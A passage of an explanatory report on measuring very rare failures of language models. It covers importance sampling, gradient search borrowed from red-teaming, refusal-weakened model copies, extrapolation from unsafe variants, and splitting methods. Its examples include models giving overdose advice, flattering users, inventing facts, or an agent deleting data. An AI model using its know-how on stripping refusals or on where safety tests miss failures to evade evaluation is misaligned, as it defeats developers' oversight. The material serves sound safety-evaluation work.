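Both search methods use the target token's logit, which is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The model outputs the target when that token has the highest logit. The methods also use gradients to estimate how much the target's logit would change if a different token were at a given position in the input.

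The first method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. It works as follows:

1. Draw some random inputs and compute the gradient of the target's logit for each.
2. Average the gradients to get a score for every possible token at every position. A high score means that the token tends to raise the target's logit when it stands there.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(score/T), then rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1. The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution.
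4. Draw inputs from this new distribution and go on updating the scores, since the average gradient depends on which inputs the method draws.
5. Weight each input that produces the target by its original probability divided by its new one, and average over all the draws.

At T = 1, if one token's score is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. At T = 0.5, the factor is about 55. Changes in probability multiply across positions, so if ten favoured tokens each become three times as likely, an input containing all ten becomes 59,049 times as likely and has a weight of 1/59,049.

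ITGIS chooses each token independently, so it has trouble when the model's output depends on combinations of tokens. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's plainer account of the work, gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. ITGIS can favour one particular token in both positions, which neglects all the other matching pairs, or it can spread its choices and leave matches to chance.

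Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores the input as a whole. Its proposal is

$$Q(x)\;\propto\;D(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs:

1. Start from an input drawn from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient there.
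3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient predicts will raise the target's logit.
4. Run the model on the changed input and decide at random whether to accept the change. The acceptance probability depends on how likely Q makes the new input compared with the old one, and corrects for any difference between the chances of proposing the change and of proposing its reversal.
5. Repeat. After enough steps, the walk visits inputs with the frequencies that Q prescribes.

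Step 3 borrows from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated red-teaming method that looks for the best attack. In step 4, the random walk sometimes accepts a less effective input and moves on, whereas an optimiser keeps only improvements and soon settles on one bad input. The time the walk spends among different kinds of failure can therefore reflect how common they are.

Each input's weight is exp(−M_t(x)/T) times an unknown constant, so inputs with high logits count for less. The tester can recover the constant because the weights must average 1. This works only if the walk reaches the different kinds of failure. If it stays near the first kind it finds, the estimate will again miss the others.

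### How the methods did on the benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, English words, Python code ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, they picked 256 random target tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The exception was the hexadecimal strings, for which there were only 159 targets on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one.

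The true probabilities came from 2³² random inputs, but each estimate could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many ordinary samples, a tester would have a 48% chance of seeing a target with probability 10⁻⁵, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing one with probability 10⁻⁹.

Both search methods beat the methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations, and all of them beat ordinary sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC suggests this is because larger models are harder to approximate by adding up the separate effects of individual tokens, and are more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. So a search that works well on a small model may not keep its advantage on a larger one.

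The overall ranking is less secure than it looks, because the search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero. This happens when none of the inputs drawn produces the target. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

where p̂ is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, a sensible imbalance for safety work, but an estimate of zero costs infinity. They therefore replaced every estimate p̂ with ap̂ᶜ + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c by comparing estimates with true probabilities for other targets. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number.

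That adjustment is fair for comparing how informative the methods are. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer testing a real model couldn't make it, because it requires the very probabilities the developer is trying to estimate. They repeated the comparison without adjusting the estimates, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. ITGIS and MHIS frequently gave estimates of zero on the rarest targets, and the better of the two activation methods now beat both by a wide margin at every model size. Some of this reversal may be due to a bug they fixed in the activation method's code, which improved its results.

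Under the new loss, the better search method still depended on model size. On a version of that loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, ITGIS averaged 225 and MHIS 456 on the one-layer model (lower is better). The two were almost level on the two-layer model. On the four-layer model, ITGIS averaged 707 and MHIS 380, but ITGIS still did better on two of the eight distributions, so a tester can't pick the right search from model size alone.

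The rarest targets are hard to score. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in 2³² inputs, so Parulekar and Liu calculate that its "true" probability has a relative error of about 48%, compared with 5% at 10⁻⁷. They don't think this noise explains the differences in how the methods behave, but it does make the methods harder to compare on these targets.

A tester who gets an estimate of zero can at least suspect that something may be wrong. A search that finds some bad inputs and misses others is more worrying, because the resulting estimate looks plausible. Wu and Hilton could detect such errors because they knew the true probabilities, which no one will know for a catastrophic failure of a commercial model.

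### Making the search cheaper

MHIS takes a lot of compute because it runs the full model and computes a gradient for every replacement it considers. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues try to avoid wasted runs by first screening each proposed replacement with a gradient-based test that takes little compute. They run the model only on replacements that pass, a technique statisticians call delayed acceptance.

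On the one-layer model, with a sample of 350 targets, the screening cut running time by 16.4% with about the same accuracy. It also saved time on the two-layer and four-layer models. A 16.4% saving allows about 20% more samples in the same time, which reduces the sampling error by less than a tenth. This gain is small compared with the difference between a good proposal and a bad one, which is a factor of thousands.

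Delayed acceptance also slows the walk, because a proposed change must pass two tests and the walk therefore accepts fewer changes. According to *Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015), the method saves computation only if the quick test approximates the slow one well enough.

The more important result came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is larger than the benchmark's models but tiny by current standards. On it, both the original MHIS and the faster version gave estimates far from the truth, and Cao and colleagues say these tended to be too low. They suspect that with the same budget of 2¹⁶ calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reached the inputs that produce the target. If so, screening out poor changes didn't solve the problem of finding those inputs.

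ARC acknowledges that its two methods are fairly simple and that more advanced samplers might have done better. It didn't try them because it was more interested in methods that don't need to find a failing input.

### Why most red teams can't supply the weights

Wu and Hilton argue that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator if the tester can compute the importance weights. They demonstrate this with MHIS, which uses a search designed to find attacks to estimate a probability. The condition is hard to meet because each weight requires knowing both how likely the red team was to write that exact query and how likely users are to send it.

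A human red-teamer can't supply the first number, the probability of writing a particular query. Someone who has just typed a question about a child's fever can't tell whether the chance of typing those exact words was 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and when it writes a query directly, multiplying these gives the probability of the whole query. But a model used for red teaming often reasons before it writes, reads the target's earlier replies, and discards its weaker attempts. The probability of the final query is then a sum over all the ways the model could have arrived at it, and there are far too many to add up.

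The second number is no easier to get. Even in a log of a billion deployment queries, most long ones appear only once, so counting can't give their probabilities. ARC suggests using the output of a generative model as the input distribution, and a developer could train one to imitate users. The estimate would then apply to the imitation's queries rather than to those of real users. Small errors would compound. If the imitation makes each token of a 200-token query 5% too likely, it makes the whole query about 17,000 times too likely.

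Long queries can require a huge number of samples even when the tester knows both probabilities exactly. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a review of the field, reports that the number of samples needed is generally proportional to the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the proposal. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a query's probability under the target and its probability under the proposal. Here the target is the distribution of failing queries in deployment. If these queries are typically 10% more likely per token under the target than under the proposal, the ratio for a 200-token query is 1.1²⁰⁰, and the tester needs roughly 190 million samples. Red-team queries usually differ from users' queries much more than this example assumes.

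Wu and Hilton avoided these problems by using short-range, artificial inputs with independent tokens. They also looked only at single-token outputs, and ARC concedes that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. But ARC suggests that failures could also be defined for more complex outputs. To measure how often a model writes buggy code, for example, one could count an output as a failure if a second model, prompted to check the code for bugs, classifies it as buggy. This defines F(x), but the weights remain as hard to compute as before.

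A developer can also take a cruder approach, using the red team's discoveries to decide which real queries to test more often, rather than weighting the red team's own queries. Suppose the red team finds that questions about children's doses are risky, and these questions make up one in a thousand deployment queries. The developer draws real queries at random from that group. Each is a thousand times as common in the test as in deployment, so its weight is 0.001, and nobody has to work out the probability of its exact wording. If the model fails on one in ten thousand of them, their contribution to p is 10⁻⁷, and the developer can measure it to within about 10% with a million test queries, compared with a billion under ordinary sampling.

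The saving is real, but the estimate covers only the group that the developer chose. It leaves out questions about adults' doses and anything else the red team didn't flag. The developer can also sample the remaining traffic, but this will catch only failures common enough to show up in an ordinary sample.

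## Estimating rare outputs with less safe copies of the model

Importance weights are much easier to calculate for a model's answers than for its users' queries. A tester can fix one query, sample answers to it from an altered copy of the model, and run each answer through both the copy and the original to calculate its exact weight. The weighted answers give an estimate of that query's elicitation probability e(x). To estimate the failure probability p, the tester would still have to average e(x) over a fair sample of deployment queries.

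### Why one refusal says little

If a tester makes a harmful request once and the model refuses, the tester can be 95% confident only that e(x) is below 0.95, because a query that gets a harmful answer 95% of the time would still pass one test in 20. Many safety tests provide even less information because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. The greedy answer to a query never changes, so a model that gives a third of its users a harmful answer could pass the test however often the tester repeats it.

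*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures how much such tests miss. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and gave them without jailbreaks to five safety-trained models. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling. An answer counted as harmful if a grading model scored it at 0.75 or more out of 1.

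| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a rise from about five requests to about 232. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the 74% figure doesn't mean that the model answers harmfully 74% of the time. The ranking of the models also depends on how many samples the tester draws. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per request it looked less safe.

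With this many samples, even small errors by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model answered them all safely. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, because even if every Olmo answer it flagged was a false alarm, its error rate was only about one in 50,000. If it was no worse on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms can explain at most about 18 of that model's 74 percentage points.

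### An unsafe copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common by altering the model's internal activity as it writes, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They then use the altered copy as the proposal for importance sampling. Suppose a copy of the medical model recommends an overdose in 20% of its answers to a question about fever medicine, and the original is 1/2,000 as likely to write each of those answers. Each of them then has a weight of 0.0005, so e(x) is 0.2 × 0.0005, or 10⁻⁴. A tester would see about 100 overdoses in 500 answers from the copy, but would need about a million answers from the original to see as many.

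Real weights vary more than this. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they may be ones the original model would hardly ever write, while the harmful answers it would write become rare in the sample and carry huge weights. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the copy close to the original.

The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. If the original contributes a fifth of the mixture, no token can be more than five times as likely under the original as under the mixture, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than five. These factors multiply across an answer, so the cap for ten tokens is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

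The second technique is to let the copy write the opening of the answer and then switch back to the original. Every token after the switch is sampled from the original, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the weight. If the switch comes after 20 tokens of a 500-token answer, the weight depends on only 20 ratios. This should work well when the opening largely determines whether the model will refuse, but badly when the harm depends on a later choice.

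The tester therefore has three settings to choose: the strength of the alteration, the share of the original in the mixture, and the point at which to switch back. Angell and colleagues choose them as follows:

1. Sample answers from copies with randomly chosen settings, using 10% of the requests.
2. Keep the harmful answers and calculate their importance weights, so that an answer counts for more if the original is likelier to write it.
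3. For each combination of settings s, calculate how likely the resulting copy Q_s would be to write those answers, and choose the combination with the highest score.

The score is

$$\sum_i w(x_i)\,F(x_i)\,\log Q_s(x_i)$$

where w is the weight of answer xᵢ and F is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Without the weights, the score would favour settings that reproduce whatever the most heavily altered copies tend to write. The search is cheap because the tester can score every combination on the same answers without drawing new ones. For all five models, the chosen settings gave a lower average error than the other alteration strengths that Angell and colleagues tried. They then used one combination per model for all the requests, so it may suit some requests poorly.

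### What the saving of 10 to 20 times means

With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is where the reported 10- to 20-fold reduction in sample size comes from. The researchers chose both sample sizes, so the true reduction for a particular request could be larger or smaller. Importance sampling was also better at detecting that a request could fail. With 500 samples, it gave a nonzero probability of failure for many requests where 1,000 ordinary samples had found no failures.

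The method also worked on requests that weren't harmful. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to measure how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user's opinion, and another 20 to measure how often they made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

These comparisons become unreliable for the rarest failures because the reference values are themselves estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are consistent with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, the reference sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which that happened. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ is thus either excluded or given a reference value at least ten times too high.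 The agreement therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates below 10⁻⁴. One published estimate, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², and checking it by ordinary sampling would require trillions of answers.

The method did worse in an outside test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 samples each. The estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for harassment and 129% for illegal goods. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The altered copy gave harmful answers about as rarely as the original did, so sampling from it had little advantage. The failures were also fairly common, with probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, and importance sampling helps less when failures are common. Liu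 and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors did.

Another of their experiments shows that estimates can be inaccurate even when the hit rate is high. A small story-writing model wrote a toxic continuation of a given opening about once in 80,000 samples, while the altered copy did so 45% of the time. Yet over repeated runs of 14,336 samples, the standard deviation of the copy's estimate was three times the true probability, compared with 2.4 times for ordinary sampling. Most runs must have missed toxic stories that the original was relatively likely to write, while a few found one and gave it an enormous weight. One advantage of the copy was that only about 11% of its runs gave an estimate of zero, compared with an expected 84% for ordinary sampling.

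### Training a copy without examples of the failure

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build their copy and some failures to tune it. Both may be unavailable for a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by instead training the copy on a score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, even if the failure never happens.

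In their main experiments, the "failure" is the appearance of a particular rare word in the continuation of a story. The substitute signal is the probability that the model gives this word at each position, whether or not it writes it. The method, Iterative Unalignment, works like this:

1. Sample 128 outputs from the current copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Score each output with the substitute signal.
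3. Subtract a penalty for how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the copy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the result.
5. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh outputs from the copy and estimate the probability with exact importance weights.

The substitute signal can be imprecise because it doesn't affect which outputs count as failures in the final estimate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. The agent must issue a delete command to do this, so a tester could train the copy to issue more delete commands. Many of the resulting deletions would be harmless and would only waste samples. A signal that misses some kinds of harmful deletion would be worse, because training could make those deletions rarer in the copy than in the original,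 and each one sampled would then have a very large weight. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce one word and used it to estimate the probability of related events. The error grew when the event also allowed other words or required additional ones.

### Effective sample size as a warning signal

The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. If it is too weak, the copy learns a few easy ways to produce the failure and neglects the rest. If it is too strong, the copy hardly ever fails. Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty during training by monitoring the effective sample size:

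$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 100 outputs with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one weight is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, it falls to about 1.2, which means that a single output determines almost the whole estimate. When the effective sample size falls below a target, the penalty increases and pulls the copy back towards the original. The calculation uses every output in the batch until at least 10% of them show the failure, and then uses only those that do.

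Although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the formula can't include the weights of failures that the copy has never produced. *The sample size required in importance sampling* proposes checking the largest weight's share of the total, but this check has the same problem. In the paper, Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case where one outcome accounts for half the answer but the proposal rarely draws it. Until that outcome appears, all the weights are equal and the check gives no warning.

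### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were a single word appearing in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens for GPT-2 Small, or 10 tokens for Gemma-2. The others involved a profanity score above a threshold, or several words together.

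For single words that GPT-2 Small produces with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained copy reduced computing time by an average factor of more than 800 at every output length and level of accuracy reported, including the time spent on training. For 50-token outputs, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Across both models and all single words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the median reduction in computing time at that accuracy was a factor of 5,670.

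A factor of ten is a loose standard, but it is enough for a developer to know whether to expect one failure a day or a thousand. The gains were much smaller for combinations of words. Computing time fell by at most a factor of 35 for three words in a fixed order and 11 for three words in any order, which the model can produce in more ways.

For more common events, the method took more computing time than it saved. Training a copy of GPT-2 Small for ten-token outputs took as long as drawing about 46,000 ordinary samples. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, ordinary sampling needs about 3/p samples to estimate a probability p to within a factor of ten, so training saves time only when p is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 10⁻⁴, using the trained copy took more than twice as much computing time as ordinary sampling.

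The reference values in these tests are far better than those for harmful requests. Yang and colleagues take about a million ordinary outputs and, for each one, add up the probability of the target word at every position until the word appears. Even outputs that never contain the word contribute to the result, so the team could measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 0.74%. This shortcut works because the event is a single word, and it makes importance sampling unnecessary for finding the probability of these events. A failure such as dangerous medical advice has no such shortcut, and it may have no good substitute signal either.

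### Extrapolating from an unsafe model to a safe one

Another approach avoids importance weights altogether. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), measure how often a model fails as they gradually make it safer, and then extrapolate to the original. They call this Logit Path Extrapolation. Their two endpoints are Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that has lost most of its tendency to refuse. At each token, they blend the two models' logits:

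$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}$$

At α = 0 this is the unsafe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The procedure for a single request is short:

1. Start near the original and move towards the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Go back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, until none of them complies.
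3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Extending this trend to α = 1 gives an estimate of about 3 in 10,000 for the original model, even though nobody has sampled that model enough to see it comply.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 attempts. They tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. They scored each method only by how reliably it ranked the requests that eventually succeeded above those that didn't, so estimates that were all 100 times too low would have scored just as well. The method also beat importance sampling,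 but their version of importance sampling drew answers directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to steady the weights.

The main uncertainty is whether the line stays straight. Pernice and Aranguri found that it was roughly straight for compliance rates below 50%, but they acknowledge that this is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. In the example above, if the rate fell twice as fast beyond α = 0.7, the true probability would be 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

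An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. Suppose the model also fails in a second way that safety training never affected, once in 10,000 answers at every value of α. Where the first kind of failure is common, the second is too rare to notice, and the line might predict a total of one in ten million for the original model. The true rate would be a thousand times higher. Drawing more answers at the same values of α would only make the tester more confident in the wrong line. Sampling the original model can expose an error of this size, but only with enough samples to see a one-in-10,000 failure.

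### What each method needs

| | Altered copy | Iterative Unalignment | Logit Path Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Parameters and internal activity | Parameters, with the ability to train them | Logits of the original and a less safe version |
| Knowledge of the failure | Examples of the behaviour, and some failures for tuning | A signal that rises as the failure becomes likelier | A version of the model in which the failure is common |
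| Work for each new query or event | Sampling only, once the tester has chosen the settings | A new round of training | Sampling at up to 20 points on the path |
| Result with unlimited samples | Correct | Correct | Correct only if the trend holds |

"Correct" in the last row assumes that the copy can produce every output that counts as a failure. All three methods also depend on a judge and need more access than an ordinary customer of a commercial model has. For a developer with a long list of harmful requests, the altered copy is probably the most convenient, because one set of settings served all 313 requests. Iterative Unalignment makes more sense for a few specific failures that are too rare to find by other means. Logit Path Extrapolation is the easiest to run and could help a developer decide which requests to study more closely, but approving a model based on the extrapolated number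 alone would be risky.

Importance sampling can also give inaccurate estimates if the developer later changes what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues built an altered copy of the model for highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold to include milder ones. When they reused the old samples, the estimate was 58% too low because the copy had rarely written the milder stories. A developer that broadens its definition of harm would need to choose a new altered copy and sample again.

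### Why long agent runs make the weights unstable

A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output y is a product with one factor for each of its L tokens:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

P is the original model, Q is the copy, and y_{<t} is everything before token t. Small differences between the two models multiply from token to token. If the original typically makes each token 1% more likely than the copy does, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens, 21,000 after 1,000 and 440 million after 2,000.

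As with long queries, this increases the number of samples the tester needs. *The sample size required in importance sampling* proves that this number is roughly the typical weight of the original model's failing outputs divided by p, provided the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much. With far fewer samples, the estimate will probably be well below the true probability, so a long run is likely to look safer than it is.

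Ordinary sampling avoids this problem because every weight is 1, and it needs about 1/p samples however long the output is. Importance sampling does better only while the typical weight of the failing outputs stays below 1. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and the copy is a million times more likely than the original to produce the first few tokens of the failing outputs. If the copy is then 1% less likely than the original to produce each further token, this advantage is gone after about 1,400 tokens, and importance sampling needs more samples than ordinary sampling for longer outputs. An agent that writes code and uses tools for several hours can easily produce more text than this.

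The experiments so far have used much shorter outputs. Yang and colleagues went up to 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that don't reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to reasoning models and conversations, but every reasoning token adds a factor to the weight, even if the judge sees only the final answer, and each further turn by the model adds more factors. A long prompt adds none, and neither do the user's replies, as long as the same simulated user responds to both models. The tester needs a simulated user whose replies are realistic.

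Switching back to the original keeps the weights from becoming extreme if the tester knows which part of the run to alter. A refusal often comes at the start of an answer, but an agent might work normally for hundreds of steps before it deletes a database. Altering only the few tokens where it chooses a dangerous command would keep nearly all the factors in the weight at 1. But if the decision depends on a plan the agent formed much earlier, those tokens may be the wrong ones to change.

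Logit Path Extrapolation has no weights to multiply, and Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to entire multi-turn tests. Long tests could still be a problem, because a small change in α affects every token. The failure rate might drop from nearly 100% to almost zero between two neighbouring values of α, leaving the tester too few points to fit a line.

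## Reaching a rare event in stages

A tester can avoid importance weights by breaking one very unlikely event into several fairly likely steps. Suppose the medical model recommends at least five times the right dose once in 100,000 queries. If one query in ten gets at least 1.1 times the right dose, one in ten of those gets at least 1.3 times, and three more such steps lead up to five times, then

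$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_2)\,P(F_4\mid F_3)\,P(F_5\mid F_4) = 0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$$

where F₁ to F₅ are the increasingly serious dosing errors. Each one-in-ten probability is easy to measure. Statisticians call this method multilevel splitting, and engineers call their version subset simulation. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, traces the engineering version to Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, who wanted to know how likely tall buildings and bridges were to fail in earthquakes. Webb and colleagues used splitting for their 2018 estimates of how often neural networks violate a required property.

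### Five steps of one in ten

The method needs a score that rises as a query gets closer to causing the failure. Here it can be the recommended dose divided by the right dose. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 queries from deployment traffic and score the model's answers.
2. Keep the 2,000 queries with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
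3. Make small random changes to these survivors until there are 20,000 queries again. Reject any change that takes the score below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep each query as common, relative to the rest, as it is in deployment.
4. Keep the top tenth again, which sets a higher threshold, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the queries cause the failure. Multiply that fraction by 0.1 for every threshold passed.

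If 2,000 of the 20,000 queries past the fourth threshold fail, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. The tester has used 20,000 queries in the first stage and 18,000 new ones in each of the next four, or 92,000 in all. If the queries within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 5%, and ordinary sampling would need more than 40 million queries to match it. The real error is larger because the changed queries resemble the ones they came from. But an event ten times rarer takes only one more stage of 18,000 new queries, whereas ordinary sampling would need ten times as many queries as before.

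Step 3 requires the tester to know how much more likely users are to send one query than another, which was part of an earlier difficulty. The tester can avoid this by fixing the query and varying only the answer, since the probabilities then come from the model itself. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adapts the staged method to models that the tester can only query, and Parulekar and Liu apply it to a model's internal activations.

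### When the score leads away from the failure

Suppose half of these overdoses come from an odd notation that the model misreads. Similar queries without the notation get the right dose, so their scores don't show that an overdose is near. A first sample of 20,000 queries contains one of these overdoses only about one time in ten. In the other nine runs, the later stages vary queries that scored well for other reasons, and small changes are unlikely to introduce the notation, so the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value. In the tenth run, the one query with the notation is kept at every stage and its variants multiply tenfold each time, so the estimate is more than five times too high. These errors cancel only when the estimates are averaged over many runs.

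*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) shows this pattern on a mathematical function designed to expose the weakness. Over 100 runs, the estimates formed two clusters. A run could reach some failures and stop as if it had succeeded, even though it had missed the region where failures were most likely. It then severely underestimated the probability of failure.

A score can also steer the search towards the less likely failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example with two random quantities, each following a standard bell curve. The system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. Nearly all failures come from the first, which exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, while the second exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million. But the score improves quickly as the second quantity starts to rise, and hardly changes with the first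 until it is close to 4. The survivors therefore have high values of the second quantity, and later samples move in that direction. A run that finds only failures from the second quantity underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 110.

Breitung also questions the confidence intervals that users of the method report. In 500 runs on a standard example without any such trap, the estimates were so skewed that an interval based on their mean and standard deviation was not meaningful. The logarithms of the estimates were close to a bell curve and gave a better basis for an interval. Even a correct interval would not reveal failures that almost every run misses.

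The perfect score for a partly written answer would be the probability that an answer beginning this way will end in the failure. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the model has written anything, this is the probability p that the tester wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ of them for an answer of just ten tokens. A tester could train another model to predict the score, but that requires examples of the failure, which ordinary sampling produces only about once in every 1/p attempts.

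### Estimating risk when some users are adversarial

An attack success rate tells a developer how often attackers succeed, but most users aren't attackers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, ask how likely a safety violation is at a given turn of a conversation when a fraction η of users is adversarial. They assume that everyone else causes almost no violations, so

$$P(\text{violation}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{adversarial user})$$

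In the experiment, a language model played the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B in 2,016 conversations of 20 turns, about half of them on harmful subjects. An answer counted as a violation if Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, gave it more than an 80% chance of being unsafe. Attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on the turn. If one user in a thousand is adversarial, the overall probability of a successful attack is between about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

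A conversation has no natural measure of how close it came to a violation, so Wang and colleagues derive one from the judge's internal activity. They average this activity over the answer, compress it to 64 numbers, and score the answer by its position along the direction in which answers differ most. They then use splitting to estimate how often the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Some answers above the threshold are harmless and some violations fall below it, so a calibration step converts one probability into the other:

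$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{score above threshold}) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that lie above the threshold. Both come from answers the judge has already labelled. With a 5 × 10⁻⁵ probability that the score exceeds the threshold, 90% precision and 30% recall, the estimated violation probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 / 0.3 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

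For adversarial fractions from one in a thousand to one in ten, the estimates had a mean relative error of 2.6%. But the reference values were themselves uncertain by 27.9% on average (half the width of their confidence intervals), so the result shows close agreement with the references, not 2.6% accuracy about the true risk. A similar score, based on the line from typical safe answers to typical violations, did almost as well, but four other ways of scoring the same internal activity did much worse:

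| Score | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Position along the direction of greatest variation | 2.6% |
| Position on the line from typical safe answers to typical violations | 2.8% |
| Fisher discriminant, a standard way to separate two groups | 17% |
| Distance from the centre of the violations, adjusted for their spread | 57% |
| Logistic regression trained to recognise violations | 115% |
| The same safe-to-violation line, rotated by 90 degrees | about 4,000% |

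The rotated line had been the most accurate score in an earlier test on images of handwritten digits. More sampling didn't correct the error from a poor score. Estimates based on the adjusted distance stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value as the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

Small mistakes about harmless users can distort the estimate greatly. Suppose one user in a thousand is adversarial. If the other 999 users' conversations cross the threshold even a thousandth as often as the adversarial ones do, the estimate roughly doubles. Of the six scores, logistic regression was the best at separating violations from other answers by a common measure, but it ranked second to last in the final estimates.

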